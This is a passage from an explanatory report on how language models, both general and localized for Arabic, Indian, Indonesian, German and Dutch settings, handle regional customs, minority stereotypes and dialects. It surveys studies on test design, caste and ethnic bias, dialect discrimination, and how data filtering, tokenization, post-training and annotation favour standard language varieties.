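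Such a test may reward the norms of a minority, since far more Arabs live outside the Gulf than in it. A GPT model wrote ACVA's statements, so a localized model could score well by matching an American model's idea of Arabs. The Saudi team behind ALLaM used ACVA to evaluate their model. Keleg's paper is an argument about tests and training data, and it doesn't measure whether ALLaM or any other model favours Gulf customs.

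Having Arabic speakers check the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Keleg cites two studies in which Arabic speakers judged posts in dialects they did not speak. In one they labelled hate speech more harshly, and in the other they were worse at recognizing sarcasm. They may have misunderstood the words, the customs or both. Keleg recommends building research teams from across the Arab world, and asking people in each region what they want from a model before deciding what it should know.

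Some newer datasets record which country a custom belongs to. *Palm* (2025) contains human-written requests and answers covering the 22 Arab countries, in Modern Standard Arabic and ten dialects. Some concern a particular country, while others, on subjects such as technology, concern the Arab world as a whole. A developer can use the dataset to teach a model which customs are Moroccan, for example. Al Kautsar and colleagues' conversations, which cover 13 countries, also identify the country. ALLaM scored higher on them when the prompt named the country, which suggests that, like the general models in the Indian study, it has information about some local customs that it doesn't use unless the prompt names the country.

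### Jakarta as Indonesia

Aji and Cohn removed questions centred on Jakarta from *COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023). The test's creators wanted an alternative to tests translated from English, and they deliberately limited theirs to the capital because customs vary so much around the country. Five writers familiar with the city produced 559 questions. In one, a child wins a place at the University of Indonesia and the model must decide what the family eats. The right answer is yellow rice, a dish for celebrations.

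Wibowo and colleagues explain this choice in the paper, but in their summary they describe the results as showing how well models understand "the local nuances of Indonesian". The people who set the human standard of about 95 percent were also familiar with Jakarta's culture.

The study included two localized models, SeaLLM and Sailor. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on COPAL-ID with the percentage on an older test that translators had adapted from English:

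| Model | Test translated from English | COPAL-ID |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (general) | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| SeaLLM (localized) | 77.8 | 73.2 |
| Sailor (localized) | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 (general) | 97.2 | 92.1 |

BLOOMZ was the best of the open general models on COPAL-ID. The localized models barely beat it on the translated questions but beat it by 6 to 7 points on COPAL-ID, so they seem to have had more knowledge of local life. The scores don't show how much of that knowledge was about Indonesia in general and how much was about the capital. GPT-4 scored far higher than BLOOMZ and the localized models, although it was not built for the region.

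A native speaker who had lived in Jakarta chose the 365 questions that Aji and Cohn kept. Someone with that background would easily recognize a reference to a Jakarta landmark, but might not notice that a custom familiar from home is unusual on other islands. If localized models improve on their starting models by more on the removed questions than on the rest, that would suggest localization mainly teaches them about the capital.

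### Differences between countries

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether asking models in the local language elicits local customs. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. Four general models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to estimate each society's average ratings, and the researchers compared these estimates with the survey results.

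The models made societies look too similar. On average, the differences they estimated between societies were only 43 to 49 percent as large as the real ones. Using the survey's own languages for 16 of the societies restored 22 to 69 percent of the missing variation, depending on the model. A model that shows 45 percent of the real variation in English would then show 57 to 83 percent in the survey's languages.

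In a further experiment with four countries, the larger differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, even when the prompt was in Arabic and named the country. This fits Keleg's concern that models treat Arabs as one group.

The results reveal little about differences within a society, because the study reduces each society to one average. Suppose half of a country rates kissing in public at 2 and the other half rates it at −2. The average is 0, the same as in a country where everyone rates it at 0. A model that estimates 0 for both countries gets a perfect score but misses the deep disagreement in the first. The samples were also far from representative, since on average 70 percent of participants were students. Asking a model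 questions in Indonesian might bring its answers closer to the Indonesian average without bringing them closer to Acehnese customs, and it could even push them further towards the majority's customs.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a country. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. The ratings were less close to what Americans had said in the survey. So a user who names no country may get a model's idea of American norms, and one who names India but no region may get the norms of its north and centre.

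### What would a better default be?

A model has to assume something when a question names no region. Someone who asks what to give new parents in India wants a suggestion, not a survey of all 28 states. Madhusudan and colleagues use an even choice for comparison, in which each of five regions' answers is chosen 20 percent of the time. Answering this way would not be an improvement, because the regions have different populations and the user would get a different "Indian" custom on each attempt. A departure from 20 percent is therefore not necessarily a fault.

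This defence justifies having a default but not hiding it. The tests, however, made it hard for models to disclose their defaults. The Indian multiple-choice task required only a single letter, and ACVA accepts only true or false. Even in the task that named the region, the grader marked down extra detail. In an ordinary conversation, however, a model can add a sentence saying where a custom applies.

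A model should add more regional detail when the answer varies more between regions. People from all five Indian regions agreed that tinted car windows are not allowed, so one answer is enough. For shop discounts, a model could say that they are most common around Diwali, or around Durga Puja in the east. If a mistake could embarrass the user, as with clothes for a wedding, the model could ask where the event will be.

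A model could also guess the region from the user's language, but that is less reliable. A Hindi speaker may live in Chennai, in the Tamil-speaking south, and Modern Standard Arabic gives no clue to the writer's country. Moroccan dialect is a better clue, though a Moroccan might be asking about a dinner in Riyadh. Customs also vary within a region, by religion, caste and class, and between towns and villages.

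Developers are unlikely to train models to answer this way while their tests penalize it. A fairer test would give credit for describing the variation correctly and mark an answer wrong if it presents one region's custom as the whole country's. Madhusudan and colleagues have already collected regional answers that could be used for grading. Keleg suggests a smaller change to ACVA, adding "most Arabs" to statements like the one about Islam. That would make the statement more accurate, but a model that learned only what most Arabs do would still be of little use to other Arabs.

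## How do models judge and portray minorities inside a culture?

A model can know a group's customs and still treat its members badly. It may judge them more harshly than other people, which researchers test by changing only the group in a situation and comparing the model's choices. It may leave them out of the stories it writes, which researchers test by counting who appears in a large number of stories and comparing that with the population. It may also edit their messages until they sound like someone else, which researchers test by checking which of the writer's expressions remain after the edit. Most of these tests used general models, but the few that compared them directly with localized models suggest that localization can strengthen a model's stereotypes.

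### Caste, region, tribe and religion in India

In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general models on 85 Indian groups: 24 castes, 12 religions and sects, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. With help from sociologists, they listed more than 1,800 topics where prejudice might appear, such as pickpocketing and scholarships. GPT-4o turned the topics into scenarios, and human reviewers kept about 20,000 of them.

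In one task, the model chooses the more plausible of two versions of an event that differ only in the group named, such as a Hindu or a Muslim man caught picking a tourist's pocket. In another, it assigns blame or credit for an incident involving two groups, although the text doesn't indicate who deserves it. In a third, it writes advice, stories or reports.

For the first two tasks, the researchers ranked the groups by how often the models chose them, separately for good and bad situations, and subtracted one rank from the other:

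rank shift = rank in bad situations − rank in good situations

A caste's shift is its blame rank minus its credit rank. If models choose a caste third most often for blame and twentieth most often for credit, its shift is 3 − 20 = −17. Comparing the two ranks distinguishes prejudice from a tendency to choose the same group for everything.

On the blame-and-credit task, Dalits, whom other castes historically treated as untouchable, had a negative shift on average, and Brahmins, traditionally the priestly caste, had a positive one. Biharis, Haryanvis, Jharkhandis and people from the north-east also had negative shifts, as did tribes when the researchers paired them with the dominant group of their region. Models judged Haryanvis harshly even though Haryana is in northern India, one of the regions whose customs models tend to present as typical of the country.

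How often the models chose each group in comparisons shows the strength of their preferences better than the ranks, which give only the order. In the plausibility scenarios about crime, they chose Dalits nearly 70 percent of the time and Brahmins less than 35 percent.

Larger religions and sects tended to have negative shifts, while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis had positive ones, so the results for religion did not follow a simple majority-minority pattern. Hindus are about 80 percent of India's population, and Jains number about 4.5 million. The larger religions may have negative shifts because much of the text about them concerns political conflict, but the researchers did not test this.

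A positive result for a small religion may also not help many of its members. Most Mahars, a large Dalit caste in western India, converted to Buddhism in response to caste injustice. The same person might therefore do well in this test as a Buddhist and badly as a Dalit. Nawale and colleagues did not test combinations of identities.

Some models avoided many of the questions. On the plausibility task, GPT-4o declined to choose between castes in 90 percent of the bad situations, compared with 0.9 percent for the largest Llama model. But GPT-4o was not as cautious in longer writing. When asked for stories and reports that involved two groups and two stereotypes, without being told which stereotype belonged to which group, it matched castes with the expected stereotypes 61 percent of the time. The Llama model did so 76 percent of the time.

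Across the tasks, models linked stereotypes to tribes less often than to castes or religions. Nawale and colleagues suggest that this is because tribes are underrepresented in the models, so a low stereotype score can mean that a model has little information about a group rather than that it treats the group fairly.

None of the 14 models comes from an Indian developer. Training on more Indian text might teach a model more about Dalit life but also more of the prejudice that Dalits face, and the study can't show which effect would be larger.

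### Indonesian stereotypes before and after localization

The best evidence on that question comes from Indonesia. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word or phrase. One sentence in each pair repeats a common stereotype, and the other contradicts it. For example, one says Sundanese people are known for being friendly, and the other says they are known for being cold. Five Indonesians checked the pairs, and only pairs that at least three of them agreed on stayed in the test. GPT-5 then translated the pairs into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, a language of southern Sulawesi, and native speakers corrected the translations.

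The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50. The table combines the published scores for five subject areas and lists each starting model's score before the localized model's. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the researchers tested the versions of SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI built on Gemma 2, as the pattern of scores suggests.

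| Starting model and localized model | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Makasar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Komodo | 56.4 / 59.0 | 52.9 / 55.0 | 47.8 / 51.8 | 50.9 / 54.0 |
| Qwen2, SeaLLM v3 | 62.9 / 63.6 | 50.4 / 53.9 | 50.4 / 51.1 | 48.5 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Sailor2 | 61.9 / 69.5 | 51.7 / 58.1 | 49.6 / 58.1 | 48.0 / 50.0 |
| Gemma 2, SEA-LION v3 | 60.7 / 64.5 | 49.8 / 53.1 | 55.7 / 55.7 | 50.6 / 52.8 |
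| Gemma 2, Sahabat-AI | 60.7 / 65.6 | 49.8 / 54.4 | 55.7 / 58.8 | 50.6 / 53.3 |

The localized model scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons and the same in the other, a consistent pattern even though many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. Sailor2 changed the most, gaining 8.5 points in Sundanese.

A higher score may reflect a better grasp of the language rather than more prejudice. A model that barely understands Makasar will choose almost at random and score about 50, the same as an unbiased model. Once it learns the language, its score may rise simply because it can tell the two sentences apart. This could explain part of the increase in the local languages. Sahabat-AI also scored higher than Gemma 2 in Indonesian, by about 5 points, but the explanation is weaker there because Gemma 2 already handled Indonesian fairly well.

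Nearly half of the pairs concern economic status rather than minorities, and some of the stereotypes are flattering, such as that Sundanese people are friendly. The results therefore show that localized models prefer familiar Indonesian generalizations, but not that they have become more hostile to small ethnic groups.

Small groups are hard to include in this kind of test, because the reviewers had to recognize each stereotype and many groups are too little known to have one. Hanif and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which models choose positive or negative labels for 336 religions, ethnic groups, universities and other entities. One model described the Korowai, a marginalized people in Papua, as lawless and the Sundanese as law-abiding. They tested four general models and no localized ones, so it's unclear how localization would affect the labels chosen for the Korowai.

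### Does local text carry local prejudice?

To see how training text affects stereotypes, Hanif and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. A model trained on Indonesian web pages preferred the stereotyped sentence 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for one trained on Wikipedia and 54.6 percent for one trained on news. Replacing a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia raised the score in all the languages tested. Adding local languages to web text usually raised it too, though the mixture with the most local text scored lower in Indonesian. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, models trained on edited text may pick up somewhat less prejudice than models trained on general web text.

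Other studies kept the model the same and changed the language of the prompt. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), Llama 3 wrote debates in which some group had to play a negative role. In debates on religion, it gave that role to Arabs 94.8 percent of the time in English, but to Indians 62.1 percent of the time in Hindi. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that about half of the harmful associations models produced appeared in at most two of ten prompt languages. A safety test in English could therefore miss many stereotypes that a Hindi speaker would see.

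The prompt language made less difference in a study of regional prejudice within China. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate the warmth and competence of people from 34 regions. Each model's rankings were similar in Chinese and English, with correlations of at least 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). The models may therefore have learned much the same hierarchy of regions in both languages.

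Knowledge of local prejudice can also be useful. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on local data generally made them better at recognizing stereotypes specific to a culture, which would help a website's moderators find abusive posts. One explanation it offers is that safety training makes models less able to process harmful text, and that the fine-tuning partly undid this. If so, fine-tuning on local data could make a model better at moderation but less careful as a chatbot, which would fit the earlier finding that Sahabat-AI gave unsafe answers more often than Gemma 2.

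### Speakers of dialect

The way people write can also reveal their background. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models described speakers of African American English more negatively than speakers of standard American English, even when the sentences meant the same thing. Researchers have since looked for similar prejudice in other languages.

More than 40 percent of Germans speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions made for the study. It presented ten models with one writer using dialect and another using standard German, and asked them to assign adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy" to each. In a second task, the models made decisions about the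 writers, such as which one should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

The decision score is the share of choices that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Given only the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so it made the stereotyped choice about 95 times in 100. Naming the dialect instead of showing it usually made the bias stronger. When the researchers scrambled words and letters in the standard German text, most models judged its writer less harshly than the dialect writer, so these models were not simply treating dialect as bad spelling.

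Surveys show that Germans see dialect speakers as friendlier than speakers of standard German. In the adjective task, the models more often attached "unfriendly" words to the dialect writer, but in the decision task they followed the human stereotype. Using only one task could therefore give the wrong idea of how a model treats dialect speakers.

One of the ten models, Leo-HessianAI, is a version of Llama 2 localized for German. It showed fairly weak bias in decisions based on the passages. On a standard scale of effect size, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, its results for the six traits ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, compared with 0.45 to 1.02 for Llama 3.1 of the same size. This doesn't show that German training reduced the bias, because Bui and colleagues did not test Llama 2. In their study, larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because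 they encode more information about society. Leo-HessianAI may have looked fairer partly because it was older and less capable.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and takes words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. For example, *doekoe* (money) comes from Sranan, a language of Suriname.

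The researchers analysed responses from 83 Dutch speakers. A timed task, meant to capture automatic associations, measured how quickly they connected Straattaal words with people of migrant background. In a rating task, they gave their opinions directly. The models did the same rating task, but a word-association task replaced the timed one. People and models both linked Straattaal strongly with migrants, and in the word-association task the link was stronger in larger and newer models.

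The link is partly accurate, since Straattaal did emerge among migrants and their neighbours. It becomes harmful if, for example, a model that screens job applications marks someone down for using *doekoe* in a message. Oldenhof and colleagues measured the association but did not test such decisions. Their main comparison is between people and models, so it does not show what further training on Dutch would do. But if models learn such attitudes from text by Dutch speakers, more of it could easily reinforce them.

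### Who appears in the stories?

A model can leave a group out without ever insulting it. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a general model since replaced by newer ones, write 7,200 stories in English about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because the rituals usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half the prompts asked the model to mention caste where relevant, and the researchers used the other half to study religion.

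The researchers sorted the castes into the government's categories and compared each category's share of the stories with census figures for each state. With the basic prompt, the model wrote each story without seeing the others. The "General" castes, which India's affirmative-action programmes don't cover, were heavily overrepresented in these stories. Their share of birth stories was 54 percentage points above their share of the population in Uttar Pradesh and 34 points above it in Odisha.

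In two other versions, the model was given its earlier stories and asked to write "another" or "a different" one. This made the mix of castes more representative in some states but not in others. In Rajasthan, asking for "another" birth story pushed the General castes below their share of the population, while asking for "a different" one brought all the groups close to theirs. In Uttar Pradesh, the General castes remained well above their share in both versions.

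Hindus were also overrepresented in every state with the basic prompt, and asking for variety made little difference except in Odisha. There the model wrote more stories about tribal people but often called them "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented caste names, which made up 18.2 percent of the total. The model seemed to be adding groups it had very little information about.

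The weddings had a different problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about far more marriages between caste categories than really take place. Seth and colleagues suggest that it chose the bride's and groom's castes independently. If pᵢ is the share of category i in the population, the chance that two independently chosen people belong to different categories is:

P(different categories) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If three categories made up 50, 30 and 20 percent of a population and people married without regard to category, 62 percent of weddings would be between people from different categories (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62). The rates in the stories were close to what this formula predicts from the real shares, but many Indian families still oppose such marriages. Stories can therefore include the right number of people from each group and still give an inaccurate picture of how they live.

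Seth and colleagues argue that models are "winner-take-all", meaning that a group that is common in the training text becomes almost universal in the stories. Muslims make up 14 percent of India's population and much has been written about them, yet they rarely appeared in the stories. If the argument is right, training an Indian model on more text about minorities might not be enough to bring them into its stories. But the researchers had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they couldn't compare the share of Muslims in the stories with the share in the text. Running the same prompts on a model localized for India and on the model it was built from would show whether local training helps.

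### Editing out a way of speaking

When a chatbot edits someone's email, it may remove expressions that mark where the writer comes from. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured this for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They listed 108 typical expressions, such as "do the needful" (do what is necessary) in Indian English and the particle "lah" in Singaporean English. They then had five small open models edit emails, social media posts and news articles.

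When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53 percent of the listed expressions. They removed 72 percent of those that express politeness or social relations, such as "respected sir", compared with 37 percent of distinctive vocabulary. The paper's headline figure is only about 10 percent, apparently because that average includes many texts that contained no listed expressions.

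Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29 percent. But keeping a word did not always preserve its meaning. One model left "kindly" in a sentence but changed the rest so that the word no longer conveyed respect for a superior.

The writer may have wanted some of these edits. An Indian applying for a job in London might be glad to lose "do the needful", while someone writing to a senior colleague in Delhi might want to keep it. The researchers did not ask speakers of these varieties what they thought of the edits.

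None of the five models was localized for India, Singapore or Nigeria. A model trained on Indian office emails, where "do the needful" is common, might learn to leave the phrase alone. But it could still learn to remove it if its developers used examples from general models to train it to edit.

Even a model that preserved Indian English might not help minorities within India, because many Indians who write professional English are already well educated. A more direct test of localization would be to give an Indonesian model a message in Indonesian that uses Javanese forms of address and ask it to make the message more polite. If the model replaced those forms with standard Indonesian ones, it would be removing Javanese usage in the same way that general models remove features of Indian English.

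## Where in development does the majority's language gain its advantage?

Standard varieties gain an advantage at almost every stage of building a language model, but for most stages the evidence is only correlational. The best evidence is for the filtering of web text, which removes some dialects more often than standard text, and for post-training, which can greatly change how often a model writes in dialect.

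Most of this research tested general models or the data behind them. It also matters for localized models, because developers who fine-tune Llama or Gemma inherit the training text, the filters and the method of splitting words that Meta or Google chose. They control only the later stages: any extra training text, the example answers, the tests and the people who judge answers.

The question "How much does the breakfast cost?" can show what happens at each stage of development. *When Alignment Hurts* (Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues, 2025) gives it in several kinds of Arabic. In Egyptian Arabic it is *bkam al-fitar*, which has no separate word for "cost", and in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) it is *kam taklifat al-iftar*.

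### Collecting web text

People are more likely to type *bkam al-fitar* in a chat than in a news article, so a collection built from news sites may not include it. About 60 percent of *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of text for training Somali models, is news and blogs, and none of it is conversational. It covers only Standard Somali and leaves out Maay Maay, which many people in southern Somalia speak.

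Developers can only search for a language variety that has a label, which is why Platzgummer and colleagues describe international language codes as gatekeepers. Bavarian has a code, so researchers can catalogue Bavarian text separately. About 300,000 people use the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, every day, but those dialects are usually grouped into broader categories.

A program then guesses the language of each page, mainly from its spelling. During the download, the developers of a German model described in *From Data to Device* (2026) kept only the pages that such a program labelled German. Such programs may label a dialect page as the standard language, so that nobody can tell how much dialect the collection contains, or they may fail to recognize the page, which then never enters the collection.

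Evidence that these programs handle dialect worse comes from English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automatic filters on web pages that a classifier had identified as either African American English or the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen, including language filters, gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. A lower score makes removal more likely, but the amount of text lost depends on the threshold developers set. The two sets of pages may have differed in subject as well as dialect.

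### Filtering for quality

Developers also remove pages that look offensive, repetitive or badly written. The clearest measurement of how this affects a dialect comes from C4, a large collection of English web pages. It exists in two versions, one of which leaves out every page that contains a word from a block list. The counts by Deas and colleagues make it possible to compare the two:

| | All pages | Pages classified as African American English |
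|---|---|---|
| Without the block list | 395 million | 447,032 |
| With the block list | 365 million | 280,604 |
| Share removed | 8% | 37% |

The list removed pages that a classifier had labelled as African American English nearly five times as often as pages in general. Some of these removals were intended, since the list targets obscene and abusive text. The classifier also makes many mistakes. Native speakers found features of African American English in fewer than half of the sampled pages it had labelled with lower confidence, and even less often in those it had labelled with the highest confidence. Many of those pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

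Filtering also changes what kind of dialect remains. Native speakers thought that 51 percent of the pages with African American English features in the filtered version were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. About 12 percent of the pages classified as African American English shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this text would learn a distorted version of the dialect.

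Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

Even simple filtering rules could affect dialects more than the standard variety. *FineWeb2* (2025), a procedure for cleaning web text in many languages, removes documents with fewer than 50 words or fewer than two stop words (very common words like "the"). If developers take their list of stop words from standard text, a page that spells those words as dialect speakers pronounce them is more likely to be removed.

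### Splitting words into tokens

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words and unusual spellings remain split into several.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gives an English example: "building" can be one token, while "buildin'" may become three ("build", "in" and the apostrophe). Suppose that every other word in a sentence is a single token:

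- "He was building a wall" = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 tokens
- "He was buildin' a wall" = 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 tokens

The dialect sentence is 1.4 times as long in tokens (7 ÷ 5). Platzgummer and colleagues point out that many companies charge by the token and that a model can only take in a limited number at once. Dialect speakers may therefore pay more and run out of space sooner.

The difference in English is much smaller over longer texts. Yang compared tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard American English. The original tweets used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, or about 7 more in a 100-word message. In another set of texts, the Indian and Singaporean English versions usually needed fewer tokens than the standard ones.

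Arabic dialects seem to fare worse than Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Elshabrawy and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Aya and the localized model Jais all split dialects into noticeably more pieces than MSA. One reason may be that dialects have more distinct word forms. Across versions of the same 10,000 sentences, the researchers counted 12,197 different words in MSA, 14,611 in the dialect of Cairo and 16,136 in that of Rabat. Dialects have no fixed spelling, so some of the extra words are probably the same word spelled differently.

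The effect of splitting on accuracy is less clear. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) compared token counts with scores in many languages and dialects. More splitting went with lower scores on questions that required finding an answer in a passage, but with higher scores on identifying dialects in the two models that did that task best, perhaps because small pieces preserve differences in spelling.

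Yang tested the tokenizer's role by giving nine models the same problems split into single characters, so that "building" no longer had an advantage over "buildin'". The gap in accuracy between standard and African American English widened in five models and narrowed in four, as one would expect by chance. So the way the tokenizer splits a question does not explain the gap. The tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned from text split by ordinary tokenizers.

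Yang also looked at what models would learn from each version of a problem. During training, each text produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the model's internal numbers. Yang measured how similar the gradients were, with 1 meaning that two texts would adjust the model in the same direction. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57 on average, but the standard and African American English versions of the same problem scored only 0.35. Deleting 15 percent of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect. This suggests that what a model learns from standard text may not fully carry over to dialect. But Yang calculated these adjustments without training any models, so the study can't show when the gap in accuracy arose.

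### Writing the example answers

A model pretrained on plenty of Egyptian Arabic may still learn in post-training to answer in MSA. Keleg reported in 2025 that the developers of every Arabic model surveyed except ALLaM and Fanar had relied for post-training on examples that were machine-translated or converted from older datasets. If a developer asks a program to translate English examples into "Arabic", the breakfast question will probably come out in MSA, as *kam taklifat al-iftar*. When Jon and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, it treated a request for "Arabic" as a request for MSA.

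Keleg did not measure how the translated examples affected the models. A proper test would train one copy of a model on translated examples and another on examples written by dialect speakers. The nearest evidence is the Singapore team's preference tuning of Llama 3.1, which made it much more likely to write in Moroccan Arabic. This shows that post-training can change which variety a model writes, but not that ordinary post-training caused the preference for MSA. AL-QASIDA's comparison of models before and after post-training suggests that it did cause that preference in some models.

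Preference tuning often uses a reward model, a program trained on people's judgements to score answers. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems in standard and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and depended on the subject. Scores were higher for standard English in programming problems and for African American English in logic and planning. This is some evidence against a general penalty for dialect users. However, only the questions differed, so the test doesn't show whether reward models give lower scores to answers written in dialect, which would teach a model to avoid it.

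### Labelling by people who don't speak the dialect

Developers also need people to label texts, for example as offensive or harmless. They often assign Arabic texts to these annotators at random, so a Moroccan joke may go to an Iraqi. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examines 15 datasets labelled in this way, from nine collections of tweets, comments and other sentences. The researchers used a program to rate each text from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), divided the texts into ten bands by score, and calculated how often all the annotators agreed in each band.

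In twelve of the datasets, annotators labelled things like sarcasm, sentiment or hate speech. In eight of those twelve, agreement between annotators fell clearly as the texts became more dialectal. In the other three datasets, annotators named the dialect, and agreement was high for the most dialectal texts, presumably because they contained more clues.

The decline was most consistent for texts with labels such as "neutral" or "not offensive". Keleg and colleagues suggest that people have to understand a whole text to be sure it contains nothing offensive, but can judge it offensive from a single word. One strongly dialectal comment in their data included the MSA insult "you insect". All three annotators, an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan, marked it as hate speech, which they could have done without understanding the rest.

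These results are correlations. People tend to use dialect for personal messages and MSA for formal ones, so dialect texts may be harder for anyone to judge, not just for annotators unfamiliar with the dialect. Separating the two explanations would require native speakers of each dialect to relabel the same texts. The two earlier studies of hate speech and sarcasm in dialects the annotators did not speak do support the role of unfamiliarity.

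Most datasets settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Suppose one Moroccan and two Iraqis label a Moroccan joke. If the Moroccan finds it harmless and both Iraqis misread it as an insult, the dataset records "offensive", and a model trained on it cannot learn that the only person who understood the joke disagreed.

Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes systematic ones worse. If each of three annotators independently has a 90 percent chance of labelling a text correctly, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. If unfamiliar slang cuts each person's chance to 40 percent, the result is:

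P(majority is right) = 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The majority vote is then right only 35 percent of the time, less often than any single annotator. Adding more annotators who don't speak the dialect would lower the figure further.

Labels like these can affect language models in two ways. Developers use them to build filters for offensive text, which may then remove more dialectal text from the next collection of web pages. Developers also turn labelled datasets into examples for post-training. Keleg and colleagues recommend sending MSA texts to any Arabic speaker for labelling, but strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of the dialect. This would be practical because programs identify the dialect most reliably in strongly dialectal texts.

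### Choosing the tests

Developers often judge a method of selecting training text by how well the resulting model scores on tests, so the tests influence which text is kept. Deas and colleagues note that popular English tests draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A developer who removed all African American English from the training data might therefore see no change in the scores.

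Of the collections examined, FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, had the smallest share of African American English. The dialect appeared in 0.0009 percent of its pages, compared with about 0.03 percent of pages in FineWeb, a general web collection. This roughly thirtyfold difference doesn't show that tests were the cause, since a developer might want educational text for other reasons.

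An Arabic test that accepts answers in Modern Standard Arabic gives developers no reason to train a model to write dialect phrases such as *bkam al-fitar*, and the SILMA model could top a public ranking while rarely replying in dialect.

### Do models turn dialect into MSA internally?

Another possible explanation lies inside the finished model, which represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. The model may convert *bkam al-fitar* into something like MSA in the middle layers and never fully convert it back.

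Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, tested this on MSA and the dialects of 25 cities. The test sentences were travel phrases, each available in all 26 varieties. They ran the main tests on two older multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, and smaller tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and ArabianGPT.

To measure overlap, they grouped similar lists of numbers into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the varieties. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relation. The average was about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM, much lower than for separate languages. The models still retained some information about the dialects, as a classifier trained on labelled examples could name the right variety 14 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent by chance.

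Overlap alone doesn't mean that MSA dominates, because the dialects might simply resemble each other. To measure dominance, Sallouh and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely each token x was to belong to each variety. They then compared its own variety with every other variety c:

Λ(x, c) = P(own variety | x) ÷ P(c | x)

For example, if a token from a Cairo sentence has a probability of 0.10 for Cairo and 0.05 for MSA, Λ is 2, so the token is closer to Cairo. If the probability for MSA were 0.20, Λ would be 0.5 and the token would be closer to MSA. Λ was below 1 in about 30 percent of all comparisons, and this share hardly changed from layer to layer. With separate languages, the same method had shown a sharp rise in the middle layers.

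That percentage combines all the varieties, so Sallouh and colleagues also calculated the average probability each variety received from the tokens of the others. Every variety, including MSA, stayed close to 1/26 (about 0.038), the value expected if none dominated. They conclude that a model's tendency to write MSA does not show that it processes dialect through MSA.

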